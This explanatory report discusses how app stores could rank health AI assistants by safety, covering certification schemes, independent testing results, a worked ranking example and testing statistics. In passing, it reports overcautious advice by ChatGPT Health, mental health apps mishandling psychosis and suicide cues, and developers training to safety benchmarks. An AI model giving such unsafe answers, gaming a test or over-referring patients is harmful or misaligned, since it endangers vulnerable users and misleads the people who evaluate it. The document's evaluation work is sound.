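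The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate for the responsible use of AI after working on guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn it. The certificate doesn't cover individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so it doesn't help patients choose an assistant on their phones, though it may be a good reason to trust the hospital's procedures.

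The American Psychological Association awards bronze, silver and gold badges to individual products. APA Labs' *Criteria* include evidence that the developer has tested the AI model and its safeguards, which is much more relevant to the safety of advice than anything in the HONcode. The criteria also cover version control, but they don't tie a badge to a particular version of the model. ORCHA, the British company that scored health apps for the NHS, carries out the evaluation with the association's experts.

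In *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*, Spichak (2026) interviewed Tanya Carlson, who runs the badge programme. Carlson said the badge wasn't an endorsement, an accreditation or a certification. She didn't think any applicant had ultimately failed to earn one, because companies fixed the weaknesses the evaluators found.

If every applicant passes, the badge separates good products from bad ones only if better developers are keener to apply. Any informative seal depends on this condition, and adverse selection, where worse developers are keener to apply, works against it. Carlson would presumably reply that the product is better by the time it gets the badge. HON made the same argument, and it is a fair one. Testing products with and without the badge on the same set of conversations would show whether the badged ones are better.

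URAC and the Joint Commission both depend largely on fees from the organisations they accredit, as TRUSTe did. None of these three schemes appears to have announced a revocation, but they are so new that this means little.

Common Sense Media (2026) launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May that tests AI products for children and teenagers without waiting for companies to apply, and publishes the results, including bad ones. Makers of some of the products help fund it, but according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, they can't edit its findings, and it completes an evaluation whether or not the company cooperates.

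The institute doesn't average its scores for different qualities, because an average could hide a life-threatening failure behind strengths in other areas. A severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall rating. The institute also treats wide use as a reason for more concern, since the same failure rate then affects more children.

In Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, five evaluators had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps between January and April 2026, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Wysa, which has more than six million users, got the worst rating, "Unacceptable". It responded enthusiastically to signs of psychosis and let a test user leave its suicide pathway after a single denial. Apple's App Store rated it suitable for ages nine and over. Two school-based services with far fewer users, Alongside and Sonar, got "Low" and "Minimal"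 risk ratings.

Three products are too few to show that more popular assistants tend to be more dangerous, and the school services have people who can step in. At Sonar, a human coach sends every message. But a user who chose by popularity would have picked the worst of the three. The system at Alongside, one of the safer services, still marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None".

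### Legal status as a label or a gate

Since March 2026, Apple has shown on product pages whether a health app is a regulated medical device in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area. MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026) reports that existing apps have until early 2027 to declare their status, after which Apple will refuse updates to those that haven't. The requirement applies to apps in the medical or health and fitness categories and to others that report frequent medical content, so a general assistant could fall outside it.

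Developers declare whether their own app is a regulated medical device. Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status* tells them to answer yes if a regulator has cleared the app, if it merely appears in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device database, or if they have certified it themselves under EU rules. These are very different levels of scrutiny. ORCHA's *Apple's new medical device labels* makes a similar criticism, that "visibility is not the same as validation", although ORCHA has a commercial interest because it sells validation. The label should still help people check an app's intended use and warnings before trusting it.

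In Germany, a doctor can prescribe an app at health insurers' expense only if the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has listed it. The developer first needs a CE mark, which shows that the app meets EU rules for medical devices. The institute then has three months to assess the app's safety, quality, data protection and security, and whether it has a "positive care effect", meaning that it improves patients' health or makes their care easier to get and manage.

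The developer normally has to show this effect in a comparative study. A developer with only promising early data can get a provisional listing, usually for a year, and insurers pay for the app while the developer completes the study. The institute can remove apps that fail to show the benefit, and has done so. Developers also have to report significant changes to a listed app.

This is much stronger evidence than a star rating, and it doesn't depend on the app's popularity. But listing determines who pays for an app, so unlisted apps remain available in ordinary stores, and the directory holds only a few dozen apps. A general assistant that claims no medical purpose doesn't have to meet the listing requirements. In the US, Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, reported that the FDA had approved no AI psychotherapy chatbot as of early February 2026.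 A store that required FDA approval for such chatbots would have had none to offer.

### Four ways to order the same assistants

Suppose a store has three health assistants, and that it somehow knows exactly how often each gives dangerous advice:

| Assistant | Conversations | Stars | Dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2,000,000 | 4.7 | 12 |
| Birch | 475,000 | 4.6 | 4 |
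| Cedar | 20,000 | 4.4 | 1 |

The store could order them by popularity alone. It could also set a safety floor, for example no more than five dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations, and use popularity to order whatever passes. A third option is to blend safety and popularity into one score. Finally, it could leave the order alone and show each assistant's test result beside its stars, with a button to sort by it. The results are all different:

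| Design | Order |
|---|---|
| Popularity alone | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Safety floor, then popularity | Birch, Cedar (Alder drops out) |
| Blended score, half safety and half popularity | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Test result beside the stars | Alder, Birch, Cedar by default; Cedar, Birch, Alder if the user sorts by safety |

Under the first design, the store ranks Alder, its most dangerous assistant, first. About 24,000 of Alder's two million conversations include dangerous advice. If Birch had handled all two million, about 8,000 would have included it.

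The blended score looks like a sensible compromise, but it has a serious flaw. Suppose the most used assistant gets 100 popularity points and the others lose 40 points for each tenfold drop in use, which gives Alder 100, Birch 75 and Cedar 20. For safety, each assistant starts at 100 and loses five points for every dangerous answer per 1,000 conversations, so Alder gets 40, Birch 80 and Cedar 95. If safety has weight w, the scores are:

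- Alder: 100 − 60w
- Birch: 75 + 5w
- Cedar: 20 + 75w

At w = 0.5, the scores are 70, 77.5 and 57.5, so Alder beats Cedar, the safest assistant, because it has more users. An assistant could also make up for two more dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations by getting 1.8 times as much use. The order depends heavily on the weight. Alder leads if w is below 0.38 and comes second up to 0.59, while Cedar leads only if w is above 0.79. No clinical fact determines the right weight, and every developer would have a reason to lobby for a different one.

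A safety floor avoids this trade, because no amount of popularity can make up for failing it. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but doctors, regulators and the public can at least discuss how much danger is tolerable, while few people could form a view on whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6.

The floor can let an assistant just under the limit outrank a much safer one, as Birch does here, and it gives no reward for improving beyond the limit. A store could easily keep the floor and show test results beside the stars, which would solve part of this. It could also make the floor stricter for assistants with more users, in line with Common Sense Media's view of scale.

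### How much testing a floor needs

A store has to estimate how often an assistant fails. If dangerous answers are rare, the store has to check many conversations to find any. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if testers check 3,000 random conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

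If testers see no failures in n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small failure rate p, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

Even one failure in 3,000 conversations raises the upper limit on the plausible failure rate to about 1 in 630. Birch would also have trouble proving that it meets the floor of no more than 5 failures per 1,000 conversations. If a test of 1,000 conversations found four dangerous answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per 1,000. At Birch's failure rate, a test would need about 14,000 conversations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5 per 1,000.

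If a clinician took five minutes to check each conversation and cost $150 an hour, checking 3,000 conversations would take 250 hours and cost $37,500. Software can do this for much less. Rodriguez and colleagues paid only about $10 in model fees to audit custom GPTs, though their audit was much lighter. But an AI judge also makes mistakes. If it misses one dangerous answer in five and flags none in 3,000 conversations, that result supports only the claim that the true rate is below about 1 in 800. Clinicians would have to check a random sample of the answers it passed to estimate how many it misses.

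Targeted tests need far fewer conversations. Common Sense Media currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. By the same calculation, detecting all of about 60 different disclosures would support a miss rate below 5%. If 2% of health conversations involved a crisis, missed crises would then occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 health conversations (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). Establishing the same limit with random conversations would take 3,000 with no failures, 50 times as many.

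This saving has a drawback, since targeted tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. The tests should use realistic messages, because people in a crisis don't always say so clearly. The 60 disclosures would also have to differ in substance, unlike the repeated asthma cases in the ChatGPT Health test.

A popular assistant can harm many people even if it does well on safety. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each person had one conversation and 1 in 1,000 conversations went dangerously wrong, there would be more than 230,000 dangerous conversations a week.

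### Objections to ranking by safety

Developers will train for the test, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the harm behind it. Open tests are especially exposed to this because anyone can practise on them. One example is VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots that give psychological support, which the mental health company Spring Health (2025) helped release. Testers could publish the method but keep most of the cases private, as Wu and colleagues did with NOHARM, and they could replace the cases regularly. They should also use ordinary accounts, so that the developer can't tell a test from a customer. Popularity and ratings can be gamed too, but practising on emergencies might at least improve the assistant, which inflating a conversation count doesn't do.

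A test might also reward too much caution. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would meet a minimum standard that counted only missed emergencies, and ChatGPT Health already tended to be too cautious with patients who could have stayed at home. A sensible standard would also limit false alarms, though perhaps less strictly, because an unnecessary trip to the doctor usually does less harm than an untreated blood clot.

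Testing could also entrench large firms. A $37,500 bill that OpenAI could easily pay could force a patient charity to shut down its assistant. Liu and Liu note that the money, staff and skills needed for certification are unevenly spread. This is a good reason not to make developers pay for testing. Liu and Liu suggest funding oversight through an industry-wide levy, regulatory fees or public money.

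The store could also wait to test an assistant until it reaches a certain number of users. Most medical GPTs were hardly used, so few people would be at risk in the meantime. Many GPTs share an underlying model, so the store could test that model once and then check only what each developer had changed. Popularity rankings already entrench large firms without taking safety into account. Cedar ranks last on popularity alone, but a passing result would at least put it above Alder.

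Models change often, so a test result from March may not apply in April. A seal should therefore show the model version and test date, and it should expire. Liu and Liu propose that developers check minor releases themselves and that major changes, including a new model or new standing instructions, may require independent reassessment. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for mental health AI calls for watching for results that decline across versions. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat with every release. The store would still depend on developers to report changes made on their own servers, so it would also need unannounced checks.

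The objection that users ignore labels is probably right. Few people seem to have noticed the HON logo, and a test result in small print beside the star rating may also go unnoticed. That is a reason not to rely on displayed results alone, and it supports the floor, which works even if users never notice it. People also seem to want someone else to do the checking. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 88% of UK respondents wanted the government to stop unsafe AI products and three-quarters wanted regulators, rather than companies, in charge of oversight.

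Removing an assistant can also hurt people. Earkick and Youper, two of the apps that Common Sense Media was testing, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without notice or referrals. Together they had reported more than three million users, some of whom may have moved to something worse. A store that enforces a minimum standard should warn existing users, tell them why, and point them to an alternative or a crisis line before removing an assistant. Liu and Liu similarly say that suspending a faulty feature shouldn't cut off access to crisis resources.

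Deciding who should run the tests is harder. A store has the data and can remove products, but it profits from popular ones, and OpenAI would be judging plugins that run inside its own assistant. Liu and Liu propose that accredited outsiders or bodies authorised by regulators carry out the audits, and that app stores make access conditional on the result. They describe these proposals as conceptual and still in need of validation.

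### Using ratings to find faults

Ratings are still useful for choosing among assistants that have passed a safety test, partly because the differences in their test results will often be due to chance. It makes sense to pick the one that people find clearer, faster or less annoying, and patients may be more likely to follow advice they understand.

A store can also use recent ratings to detect that something has broken. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 ratings that average 4.6, and on the day after an update 400 people give it an average of 4.3. The overall average still displays as 4.6. But if individual ratings vary by about one star, the average of 400 should be accurate to within about 0.1 stars, so a drop of 0.3 is almost certainly real. A store that tracked ratings by version would notice the drop within a day and could rerun the safety tests.

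Testers can use the text of reviews to decide what to examine. A review that describes a trip to hospital deserves a doctor's attention even if thousands of others are positive. Stores could make such reports easier to find by adding a button for "this advice harmed me or could have", which wouldn't affect the star average. Liu and Liu recommend standard ways for users, carers and clinicians to report harm, similar to those for medical devices.

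A store with limited money for testing should generally start with the assistants that have the most conversations, because an undiscovered fault in them would reach the most people.
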